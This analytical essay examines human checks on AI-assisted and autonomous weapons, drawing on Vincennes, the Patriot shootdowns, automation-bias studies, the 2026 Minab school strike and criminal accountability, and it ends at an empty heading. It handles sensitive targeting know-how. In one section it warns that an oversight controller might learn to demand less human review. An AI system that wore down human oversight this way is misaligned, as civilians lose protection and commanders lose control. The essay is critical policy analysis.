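A sailor on the Vincennes read a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Another checked a printed timetable for the flight but missed it. The ship broadcast warnings and got no answer. One officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, but others then reported that it was descending and speeding up, as an attacker would. Captain Will Rogers ordered his crew to fire about seven minutes after the Airbus took off. Two missiles hit it, and all 290 people on board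 died.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation and compared the crew's memories with the ship's recorded data. The ship's Aegis system, which links its radar to its missiles, had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing throughout and transmitting a civilian code. Fogarty concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had caused the crew to distort the data without realising it. The F-14 code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left his equipment pointed at the airport after the Airbus had flown on.

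Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed how little time Rogers had. Rogers decided to fire about 3 minutes 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. The ship's displays made it hard to see at a glance whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and the investigators recommended changing them. In a separate inquiry, the International Civil Aviation Organization found that the American warships had no equipment for listening to ordinary air traffic control, where they could have heard the airliner's crew.

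By then Rogers really was short of time, but his own decisions had helped to cause this. He had pursued the gunboats, and Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that the ship was in Iranian waters when it fired.

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 began with machine error. The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles, and can fire by itself or wait for its crew's approval. On 23 March, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because of its flight path.

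The British board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their training had not taught them to recognise false alarms. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they had no direct link to the headquarters that could have given them a wider picture. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were also too broad for the weapons Iraq was known to have. The board thought that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

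The next day the pilot of an American F-16 saw on his instruments that a radar had locked on to him, and he fired a missile at it. The radar was a Patriot's, and nobody was hurt. On 2 April Patriots near Karbala shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had displayed the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that units had by then taken their launchers out of the ready state to prevent another accidental shot. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers back to ready, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired.

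The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It found that the identification equipment worked poorly, that the batteries had too little information about friendly aircraft around them, and that a largely automatic operating mode, designed for heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to this war. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, compared with nine real missiles. The board recommended giving operators more control.

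CNA (2018) lists the loss of the Hornet as an example of fallible human judgement, while Drake's *Evaluating Autonomous Weapons Systems* treats the Patriot as an example of the flaws of semi-autonomous weapons. Both descriptions are fair, because the software misclassified the aircraft and the people in charge did not correct it. On the Vincennes in 1988, the data were correct, but the crew overrode them with a mistaken belief. The human check did not help in either case, and a machine acting on the Vincennes's measurements of altitude and transponder code might not have fired on the airliner.

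### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Experiments on decisions to use force suggest that many people give up a correct judgement when a machine disagrees. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), two experiments with 558 participants in total. Each participant saw eight pictures in a row, each shown for less than a second and marked as an enemy or an ally. One picture then reappeared without its mark. The participant decided whether to fire a drone's missile at it, heard a robot agree or disagree at random, and could then change the decision.

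When the robot's advice contradicted their decision, participants reversed it in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before the advice to about 50% after it, which is no better than chance. They switched this often even though they had recorded their own judgement before seeing the robot's, a common proposal for preventing such deference. However, they were not trained officers, and they had good reason to doubt their memories because they had only glimpsed each picture.

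Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the 2023 US directive on autonomous weapons, ran a larger experiment with Lauren Kahn, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and gave some of them advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, and this levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore leave a reviewer more trusting of AI than no course at all. Military training may not remove the problem either, since the soldiers tested by Gardony and colleagues lost their caution about answering "enemy" once they saw a threat score.

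How well a human check protects civilians depends on the share of errors it catches. If software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong, reviewers who catch 80% of the errors let 10 wrongful strikes through. Reviewers who catch a third let through about 33, though a person has approved every strike in both cases.

People also defer to each other. Drake recounts how, on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship took off early, without its no-strike list, to attack a Taliban compound in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Its video feed failed, and enemy fire pushed it off course. When the coordinates led to an empty field, the crew searched by eye and found a building that looked similar to the compound. Their superiors confirmed the new coordinates without the required check against their own no-strike list. Troops on the ground also confirmed the target, although they could not see it. The building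 was a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières, and the attack killed 42 people.

That strike had three human checks, but the other two simply relied on the first. The attack lasted 29 minutes. Staff at the Bagram air base learned 12 minutes into it that the building was a hospital, but nobody recognised the mistake for another 17 minutes, far longer than it would have taken to check the list.

### Letting software decide how much to check

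A force with many targets and few reviewers could concentrate its checks on the doubtful cases. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff propose a controller that does this automatically. The controller is part of a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon, and a human always makes the final decision to fire.

The controller takes two inputs for each target, both on a scale from 0 to 100: the software's confidence that the target is what it appears to be, and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a dial. A set of rules turns these inputs into a level of human involvement. The table shows one possible set. Lowrance and colleagues specify the two extreme corners and the middle, and the other entries interpolate between them.

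| Software's confidence | Low risk tolerance | Moderate risk tolerance | High risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Maximum | Maximum | Moderate |
| Moderate | Maximum | Moderate | Minimum |
| High | Moderate | Minimum | Minimum |

At the maximum level, a person must verify the software's work at every stage before the target passes to the next. At the minimum level, software finds and tracks the target, chooses a weapon and assesses the risk to civilians and friendly troops, and a person is involved only in the final approval. The moderate level works like the minimum one, except that a person steps in if the software's confidence or its risk assessment fails to meet a strict threshold.

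The controller uses fuzzy logic, a method that lets a value belong partly to two categories, so that a tiny change in a score does not cause a sudden jump in oversight. In the paper's example, a confidence of 66 counts as half moderate and half high, and a risk tolerance of 33 as half low and half moderate. Four rules then apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If maximum involvement counts as 1, moderate as 0.5 and minimum as 0, the table gives

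0.25 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) = 0.5

An average below 0.25 means minimum involvement and one above 0.75 means maximum, so this target gets the moderate level.

Reviewing clear targets quickly can leave much more time for doubtful ones. Twenty reviewers have 480 working hours in a day. If they spend five minutes on each of 800 clear targets, they have about two hours left for each of 200 doubtful ones.

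The software's confidence determines how closely anyone checks it, so its most confident false alarms get the least oversight, even though those errors most need a second look. Suppose the company at the edge of the village is in danger of being overrun, and its commander sets the risk tolerance to 66. The software has spotted an excavator. If it identifies the excavator as a self-propelled gun with a confidence of 33, the rules in the table average 0.5 and the target gets moderate oversight. If it is overconfident and gives a score of 100, the average is 0 and the target gets minimum oversight.

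Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers make mistakes on unfamiliar images, and they rely on the final approval to catch the mistakes that get through. But at the minimum level, the approving officer sees a file that software has assembled, with a target type, a weapon and a low risk estimate already filled in.

They also suggest that a later version could learn how much oversight to require, with rewards or penalties based on whether humans had to correct its past decisions. If hurried reviewers missed errors, the controller would be rewarded for those cases too and would learn to require less checking. Sending a random sample of high-confidence targets for full review, whatever the commander's setting, would give it better feedback. Nobody had tested the controller when the paper came out. Its design allows for more inputs, and the most useful might be the date when someone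 last verified what the target is.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Human Rights Watch (2026) established that the school stood on the inner border of a compound belonging to the Revolutionary Guard, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces.

Counts of the dead differ. Minab's prosecutor put the toll at 156, including 120 schoolchildren, while a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. Middle East Eye reported that Iran's foreign ministry spokesman put the number of dead children at 168.

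Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation gave the fullest account of the causes, speaking anonymously to Bloomberg for an article that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school site had once been part of the military compound. Satellite pictures show that walls and entrances separated it from the base by 2017, and that by 2018 it had painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an American analyst recorded the changes, but in a system not connected to the main database that informs targeting. Someone reviewed the building again in later years but did not correct the database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

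In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first strike to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. That shortened the time for finalising targets. The school, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, was entered into Maven with the other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Staff had once needed hours to prepare such lists and match them to the aims of an operation, but with Maven much of that work took minutes. Some people at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The investigators could not establish why they expected this.

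Cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff also contributed. Several teams lost about 90% of their people, leaving fewer than 20, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the site before the strike. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory. The officials do not know whether a review would have exposed the mistake.

Palantir told Bloomberg that neither the data in the system nor the job of spotting flaws in the intelligence was its responsibility, and that nothing pointed to a failure of its software. No public evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned. After the strike, the company added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag contradictions. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions have already caught some anomalies.

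An earlier account, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), blamed people alone. Former officials told Albergotti that analysts had missed changes in the pictures and public information about the school, which even appeared in Iranian business listings. They said the compound would have been a planned target on a list compiled over decades, and that people would have reviewed it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. But a reviewer with outdated information and no older picture for comparison had little reason to doubt the entry.

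The two accounts are more compatible than their headlines suggest. People created the error and failed to pass on the correction, and some of those who used Maven assumed that it would catch what they had missed. O'Connor quotes Larry Lewis, a civilian-harm researcher formerly at CNA, who says civilian casualties in his experience "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". Lewis warns that software that copies existing procedures can speed up that kind of error.

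Haste explains only part of the failure. The wrong entry had gone uncorrected for years, and a reviewer who spent an hour with the same file might also have approved it. An internet search, a comparison of two satellite pictures or a look at the 2019 note could each have exposed the error in minutes. A check's effectiveness therefore depends more on whether it brings in new information than on how long it takes. Haste still did harm because it left fewer chances to consult those sources and multiplied the effect of bad data. If one entry in 500 was as badly wrong as this one, a force would hit such a site about once every 25 days if it struck 20 targets a day, and about twice a day if it struck 1,000.

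The United States chose to act under time pressure, although there was a military reason for it. It decided when the war would start, and the school had been in the same place since at least 2018. The UN mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports.

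Some targeting experts therefore want more automation. They told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, that software could compare every proposed target with public maps and send mismatches to a person. Such a check would take seconds, so it would suit a force that handles a thousand targets a day. But it could also lead people to assume that a target without a warning must be a good one, as some Central Command staff had assumed with Maven.

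### When waiting costs lives

Delay can also kill. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf. The crew did not react in time, the ship's Phalanx gun was on standby, and 37 sailors died. The captain of the Vincennes, in the same waters a year later, knew that hesitation could be deadly. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone hit a command post in Kuwait and killed six American soldiers. That drone went undetected, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, so no human check delayed the defence. The defenders intercepted most of the other drones, but the attack shows that missing even one can be deadly.

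The US Joint Staff's revised targeting doctrine says US forces may need fully autonomous systems because of the speed of future warfare and enemies' advances in AI. According to NDTV, it says AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. The doctrine also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on the history of automated targeting says automation does not replace human thinking. The doctrine leaves commanders responsible for complying with the law, whatever tools they use.

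General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the same case for speed on 16 September, saying that the advantage in a future fight will go to the side that can "decide first, and act first" (MeriTalk, *Caine Urges Joint Force to Adapt Now for Contested, Technology-Driven War*). The same day, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-supported decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

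The argument from speed is sound for missile defence, where a late decision may be useless and few civilians are at risk. It is much weaker for strikes on a list of buildings. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders have confused the pace and number of strikes with victory. By July, Central Command had reportedly struck most of its designated targets in Iran, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November.

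Fire support lies between the two. Suppose the gun shelling the company kills one soldier every 20 minutes on average. A two-minute check then adds 0.1 expected soldier deaths. Suppose also that the target is 95% certain to be the gun, and that a strike would kill five civilians if it is not. Striking without a check would then cause 0.05 × 5, or 0.25, expected civilian deaths. If all lives count equally, a check that catches 60% of errors is worth the delay because it prevents 0.15 of those deaths, but one that catches 30% is not because it prevents only 0.075. When the check is weak, improving the identification before the shelling begins could leave both the company and the civilians better off.

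CNA found evidence that checking earlier helps protect civilians. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan moved some of its checks to a point when there was less time pressure. Before an operation, for example, it used surveillance to learn what normal civilian life in an area looked like. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions. CNA concludes that focusing only on the final decision to fire will not protect civilians well, because people who had to decide on the spot made terrible mistakes. In one case, they mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men.

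Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, thinks a person should nevertheless make the final decision in close ground combat. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) bases his argument on his own error. In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to shoot. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

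Ramos accepts that AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but he objects to letting them decide in a street full of rubble, wrecks and civilians. A child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window may be hanging out washing or aiming a rifle. Soldiers infer what such people intend from their behaviour and the setting, whereas software, in his view, only matches patterns.

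Ramos's story does not by itself support that conclusion. It describes an experienced leader who had good information and still chose wrongly, and it gives no reason to think a machine would have done worse that day. His examples are stronger because they concern people whose status depends on what they are doing. Even Wood, who is optimistic about machine recognition, finds the usual cues missing in such cases. Recognizing a self-propelled gun in a field is a different problem, and Ramos's argument does not rule out machines doing it better than a tired platoon leader.

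### What would settle the question

Armed forces could measure how well their checks work by running an exercise in which staff add known errors, such as a school still listed as a barracks or an excavator labelled as a gun, to a stream of realistic targets. Some reviewers would get 20 seconds per target, others five minutes and others half an hour. Half of each group would see only the file the software had prepared, and the other half would also see recent pictures and a no-strike list. Researchers would need about 80 planted errors in each condition to reliably detect a rise from 60% to 80% in the share of errors caught.

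If extra time helped only the reviewers who had the additional information, requiring a minimum number of minutes per target would protect few civilians. If reviewers with good information caught most errors in 20 seconds, fast review would be more defensible than it looks. The same exercise could test Lowrance and colleagues' controller using a classifier that is confidently wrong about some objects.

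Planted errors cannot show whether an autonomous weapon would do better than the people it replaces. To find out, CNA recommends comparing how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong people or objects. The comparison would have to cover similar places and targets, or weapons used at sea would look safer than drones over a city. CNA argues that using the autonomous weapon might even count as a feasible precaution under Article 57 if its error rate turned out lower.

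Real strikes could also provide evidence if forces recorded when a reviewer opened a file, what the reviewer looked at and how long the decision took. Lewis told O'Connor that whether a human or a machine decides matters less than whether anyone checks the result afterwards. The Pentagon has interviewed the people involved in the Minab strike. Its investigation was nearly complete months before September, but the Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November 2026.

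## Can operators and commanders be held responsible?

Investigators can reconstruct a chain of errors like the one behind the Minab strike without finding that anyone committed a crime. Criminal responsibility is harder to establish when the weapon is autonomous, because no person chose the object it hit.

Responsibility can be criminal, disciplinary or moral. A court can convict someone of a crime. An armed force can reprimand, demote or dismiss someone, which usually takes less proof. A person can also deserve moral blame even if no institution acts. People who write about a "responsibility gap" often mix up these kinds of responsibility, though the gap is much wider in criminal law than in ethics.

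### Sparrow's argument

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of the argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. It has not malfunctioned. It has calculated, perhaps, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow then looks for someone to hold responsible:

1. A war can be just only if someone bears responsibility for the deaths in it. Sparrow thinks we owe our enemies at least that much respect.
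2. The programmers do not bear it if they warned the user about the weapon's limits. A machine that learns from experience may also do things they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander does not bear it, because orders influence such a machine without determining what it attacks.
4. The machine cannot bear it, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible, and it is wrong to use the weapon.

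Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who act on their own but are not fully responsible for what they do.

The claim about the commander is the weakest. Sparrow's aircraft forms its own aims, which no deployed weapon does. A munition that searches for self-propelled guns only applies a profile and limits that people have chosen. Sparrow accepts that an officer who fires long-range shells takes responsibility for the risk that they go astray. He thinks holding the commander responsible becomes unfair as a machine gains autonomy, but a weapon that misclassifies a tractor is much closer to a shell than to his aircraft.

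One possible reply is that anyone who activates a weapon knowing its error rate is responsible for taking that risk. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt 2023) gives the usual conditions for moral responsibility: a person must be free to decide, capable of deciding, and able to foresee the consequences reasonably well. A commander who knows that a launch has a 2% chance of killing a family can meet all three conditions without knowing which family would be killed.

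Under this reply, the commander has to answer for the decision to expose people to a 2% risk rather than for the killing itself, and that decision may have been justified. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, 2016) compares such weapons to engineered structures like bridges, which builders design to withstand a set level of stress. If a properly built bridge fails in a freak storm, people may die without anyone being to blame.

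If Sparrow's opening premise requires a culprit for every wrongful death, it rules out ordinary artillery too, since a shell with an undetectable fault can kill a family. If it requires only that someone answer for the risk, a commander with a well-tested autonomous weapon can satisfy it.

The reply fails when nobody could have known the risk, for example because the weapon changed its own target profiles after activation. It still holds when the commander never asked for the error rate, because launching without knowing it is a choice to risk other people's lives.

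Drake would make the legality of an autonomous weapon depend partly on how likely it is that someone can be held responsible for its errors. Lawyers would weigh the difficulty of assigning responsibility against the weapon's military value, much as they weigh civilian harm against military advantage. She would ban work on autonomous weapons until someone can say at what point the difficulty outweighs the value. Nobody has a way to measure one against the other, but a ministry could apply a simpler form of her idea by refusing to field any weapon unless it can name the people who will answer for its errors.

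### When the nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite failure, in which the human operator of a highly automated system may take the blame and so protect the system and its makers. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system commanded a valve to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The valve was stuck open, and much of the blame fell on the operators who had relied on the light.

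A later case outside war shows how prosecutors may divide the blame. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault because she had been looking at her phone, but federal investigators also found that Uber's designers had made no provision for pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk.

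An operator with 20 seconds to review a file assembled by software is in a weaker position than Vasquez was, because even full attention might not expose the error. Fear of blame can also make the operator's check less effective. Drake argues that an operator who overrides the machine may face worse personal consequences than one who lets it proceed. A log like Arkin's, which records each override under the operator's name, could strengthen the incentive to defer to the machine unless it also records who accepted the machine's choice.

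Sparrow and Elish can both be right about the same death, because a court may find that nobody committed a crime and the unit may then punish the most junior person who handled the controls.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people under the Rome Statute, a 1998 treaty that makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. The prosecutor must show that the accused meant civilians to be the object of the attack. Article 30 sets intent and knowledge as the general mental standard. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events", which ICC judges have taken to require virtual certainty.

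Recklessness, or consciously taking an unjustified risk, does not meet that standard. A commander who expects a weapon to find an enemy gun, but knows that it might well hit a tractor instead, does not want to hit the tractor and is not certain that the weapon will. The Statute also makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive, but only in wars between states.

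Other law is less demanding. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", which the ICRC's commentary interprets as including recklessness but not negligence. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied the same reading in 2003 when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. ICC judges have also accepted that an indiscriminate attack can amount to an attack on civilians, so a court might infer intent from how a force used its weapons.

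People who launch autonomous weapons will typically be taking risks with civilians' lives, not trying to kill them. The legal scholar Marta Bo argues in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap* (2021) that whether the crime of attacking civilians covers them depends largely on whether a court accepts conscious risk-taking as enough. If the court requires direct intent, most of the responsibility gap remains.

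In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Bo, Laura Bruun and Vincent Boulanin conclude more broadly that existing law already provides ways to hold states and individuals responsible. Applying that law is difficult because states have not spelled out what users of these weapons must do, so investigators cannot easily show that an officer fell short. Investigators may also be unable to trace a bad outcome to a human decision.

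A German case shows how much criminal responsibility depends on what a commander knew, even when people make every decision. In September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein ordered American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked near Kunduz, in Afghanistan. The bombs killed dozens of people, many of them civilians. Germany's federal prosecutor closed the case in 2010 after concluding that Klein had believed an informant who said only insurgents were at the site. A commander who trusted a target classifier could offer the same defence, and would probably have test results to support it.

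### Command responsibility without a subordinate

Command responsibility might avoid the problem of intent. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is close to negligence, which is far easier to prove than intent.

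But the subordinate must have committed a crime, and software cannot form the intent that the crime requires. A commander also cannot punish software or report it to a prosecutor. The US Law of War Manual, which Drake quotes, places the duties on persons and says that an inanimate object could not assume an obligation. The weapon is therefore legally a tool, and a commander who launches it is its direct user, so a prosecutor has to prove the commander's own intent.

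Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can go to prison if they should have known that their soldiers were murdering civilians but overlooked the signs. The doctrine doesn't apply when they overlook signs that a machine keeps striking civilian vehicles. It still covers crimes by people who work with the machine, for example if an operator deliberately sends it against a village and the commander does nothing.

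### One tractor, four versions

Suppose the brigade supporting the company under fire has a munition that searches for self-propelled guns, with an approved target threshold of 0.95. Tests in clear weather found that at this setting it mistakes 0.1% of farm vehicles for guns. The munition passes 20 farm vehicles in the search zone. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. It dives at a tractor and kills the five family members on it.

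The table shows how responsibility changes with what people did before the launch. It assumes that the state has joined the Rome Statute and that its military law punishes reckless or grossly negligent killing. US law does this through the offence of involuntary manslaughter.

| What people did | Who could be convicted | Who could be disciplined | Who is morally responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator launched in snow, which the manual forbids | The operator, of manslaughter | The operator, and any superior who tolerated the practice | The operator, or the trainers if they never explained the limit |
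| The commander lowered the threshold to 0.80 despite a warning | The commander, of manslaughter; of a war crime if recklessness is enough | The commander | The commander |
| The commander lowered it to 0.80 because of a false error rate | Anyone who knowingly falsified the figure | Staff who should have caught the mistake | Whoever produced the figure, if careless or dishonest |
| Everyone followed the rules | Nobody | Nobody | The commander and the officials who approved the weapon answer for the risk, without blame if it was justified |

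The operator who launched the weapon in snow knew that nobody had tested it in those conditions, so the error rate was unknown. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the snow caused the death, because the weapon had a 2% chance of a false alarm even in clear weather. If the weapon had transmitted its last images, engineers could run the same software on clear pictures of a similar tractor. A score far below 0.95 would suggest that the snow caused the error. The operator is less morally to blame if the company was about to be overrun and no other weapon was in range, though the danger to soldiers did not make the weapon more accurate at recognising guns.

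The commander ignored a warning from the brigade's weapons officer that the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 0.80 is 5%. With 20 farm vehicles, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With five people on each vehicle, that is about 3.2 expected civilian deaths. Commanders may reject advice, and stopping a gun that is killing soldiers is a reason to accept some risk. But a 64% chance of killing a family is very hard to justify when a drone crew could have looked first.

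This commander is clearly reckless but may escape conviction at the ICC, because a 64% chance is not virtual certainty. With 90 farm vehicles, the chance would have been 99%, and the commander could hardly have denied knowing what would happen. An operator who heard the warning and launched anyway shares some of the blame.

The test report gave a false-alarm rate of 0.2% at the 0.80 threshold, but the true rate was 5%. The commander therefore believed the chance of hitting a farm vehicle was 4% when it was 64%. Under the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the intent or knowledge that the crime requires. The commander is also much less to blame morally, provided there was no reason to doubt the report.

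Experience could supply such a reason. If the brigade had made ten similar launches at this setting and three had hit farm vehicles, the report would be hard to believe, because a true risk of 4% per launch would produce three or more such strikes in ten launches less than 1% of the time. A commander who kept using the setting after that would be negligent at best. If the manufacturer supplied the false figure, its liability is a separate matter.

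When no rule was broken, the responsibility gap Sparrow describes does exist in criminal law, and it probably should. Convicting a commander for taking a justified 2% risk would punish them for bad luck. The commander should still be able to tell the victims' relatives who made the decision and why.

At a 2% error rate, 500 such launches would be expected to kill about ten families, and it is almost certain that at least one would die. A commander who orders a single launch doesn't know that it will kill civilians, but the official who approves the weapon for the whole campaign knows that some launches will. That official should therefore have to defend the error rate in public, even though approving the weapon isn't the same as attacking civilians on purpose, just as a minister who approves a motorway doesn't intend the crashes on it.

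### What has happened after real strikes

There appears to be no public record of any state prosecuting or disciplining an operator or commander because an autonomous weapon killed civilians, or because someone approved a wrongful target that AI had recommended. The inquiries into the 2003 Patriot shootdowns apparently led to no criminal charges.

The 2015 attack on the Kunduz hospital suggests how a military might treat operators and commanders after an autonomous weapon hits civilians. Drake classes the AC-130 gunship as a semi-autonomous weapon, although its crew chose the building by eye. The military investigation found a series of human errors, equipment failures and procedural mistakes that it could not attribute to any one person. It concluded that the attack was unintentional and therefore not a war crime. Sixteen people received administrative punishments, but nobody faced a criminal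 trial.

Israel reacted more quickly in April 2024, after its drones struck vehicles in Gaza and killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers. Within days it dismissed two officers and reprimanded others after finding they had breached its rules on opening fire. Nothing published suggests that software chose the vehicles as targets.

In both cases the armed force investigated itself and punished departures from procedure, which are easier to prove than intent. A force that relaxes its procedures can therefore discipline fewer people. For example, an officer who spends 20 seconds on a target breaks no rule if 20 seconds is normal practice.

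### Signing before the battle

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes establishing responsibility before fighting starts. A commander would sign an "advance control directive" that sets out what an autonomous system may do after activation. She borrows the idea from medicine, where patients sign advance care directives about how doctors should treat them once they can no longer decide for themselves.

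She is most concerned with systems that people cannot follow in real time. A missile defence acts too fast, an underwater drone may do nothing of interest for weeks, and a swarm does too many things at once. Before signing, commanders would therefore work with the system in development, exercises and simulation. Engineers would slow down a fast system so that commanders could examine each decision, and speed up a slow one so that commanders did not lose concentration. For a swarm, engineers would run many simulated missions and show commanders how the results varied.

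After an incident, a legal review could compare what the system did with what the directive allowed. Devitt does not specify which legal requirements or operating limits a directive should contain, and she concedes that a contract may not explain behaviour that emerges unexpectedly.

A directive would help a great deal in the tractor case if it recorded the 0.95 threshold, the restriction to clear weather, the tested error rate and the name of anyone allowed to change a setting. The operator who used the system in snow and the commander who lowered the threshold to 0.80 could not then say they did not know the limits.

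The medical comparison is limited because patients who sign a directive accept risks to themselves, whereas a commander accepts risks on behalf of farmers who have no say. Like patients, commanders also struggle to foresee the circumstances in which their directive will apply. A commander who signs in March, for example, may not expect refugees to fill the search zone in May. A commander's directive should therefore expire quickly, and sooner if the facts behind it change.

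The signature could also create one of Elish's crumple zones. A major who signs beneath a long technical report cannot check it, but would be blamed if it was wrong. It would be fairer for the head of testing to sign for the error rates and the conditions in which they hold, and for the commander to sign for the decision to accept those error rates in a particular place.

### What states have written on accountability

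Under the UN expert group's (GGE on LAWS) draft of 18 December 2025, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible at all times, because they cannot transfer responsibility and accountability to machines. States "must ensure individual accountability", including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command. They should provide understandable controls, guidance and training, and must take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations. The draft also requires effective internal mechanisms for investigating, reporting and acting on incidents that may have broken the law.

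Delegates in Geneva in September 2026 argued about the duty to investigate, while hardly anyone disputed the principle about machines. Ukraine's delegate called the duty a customary rule that is not solely a state's internal affair, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The chair nevertheless cut back the paragraph on this duty on 3 September, telling delegates that it now held only the essence, without "dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to a United Nations transcript.

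The cut removed the words about investigating, reporting and taking action. That afternoon the British delegate said the sentence now seemed to lack an object and suggested mechanisms "for addressing" incidents. Russia wanted states only to be "encouraged" to have such mechanisms. The United States preferred "need to" over "must" because it did not think current law contains this duty. Panama asked to keep "must". The United Nations transcript of that session shows no agreement on the point before the chair moved on.

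Delegates also argued about traceability. Britain explained that the term usually means being able to reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an AI system's output, not tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. Israel said the standard was unclear and backed an American proposal to delete the passage. Pakistan's delegate could not see how anyone would ensure accountability without it. The adopted report dropped the term, as Human Rights Watch found, but kept some measures on responsibility and accountability.

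Pakistan had the better argument. Traceability as Britain defines it does not show who is to blame, but without it an investigator cannot tell whether snow, a lowered threshold or a bad test report led to the strike on the tractor.

Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a campaign statement to the expert group in March, says that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Control is necessary but does not guarantee accountability. The commander who ignored the warning fully controlled the threshold and might still escape conviction for a war crime.

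### Narrowing the gap

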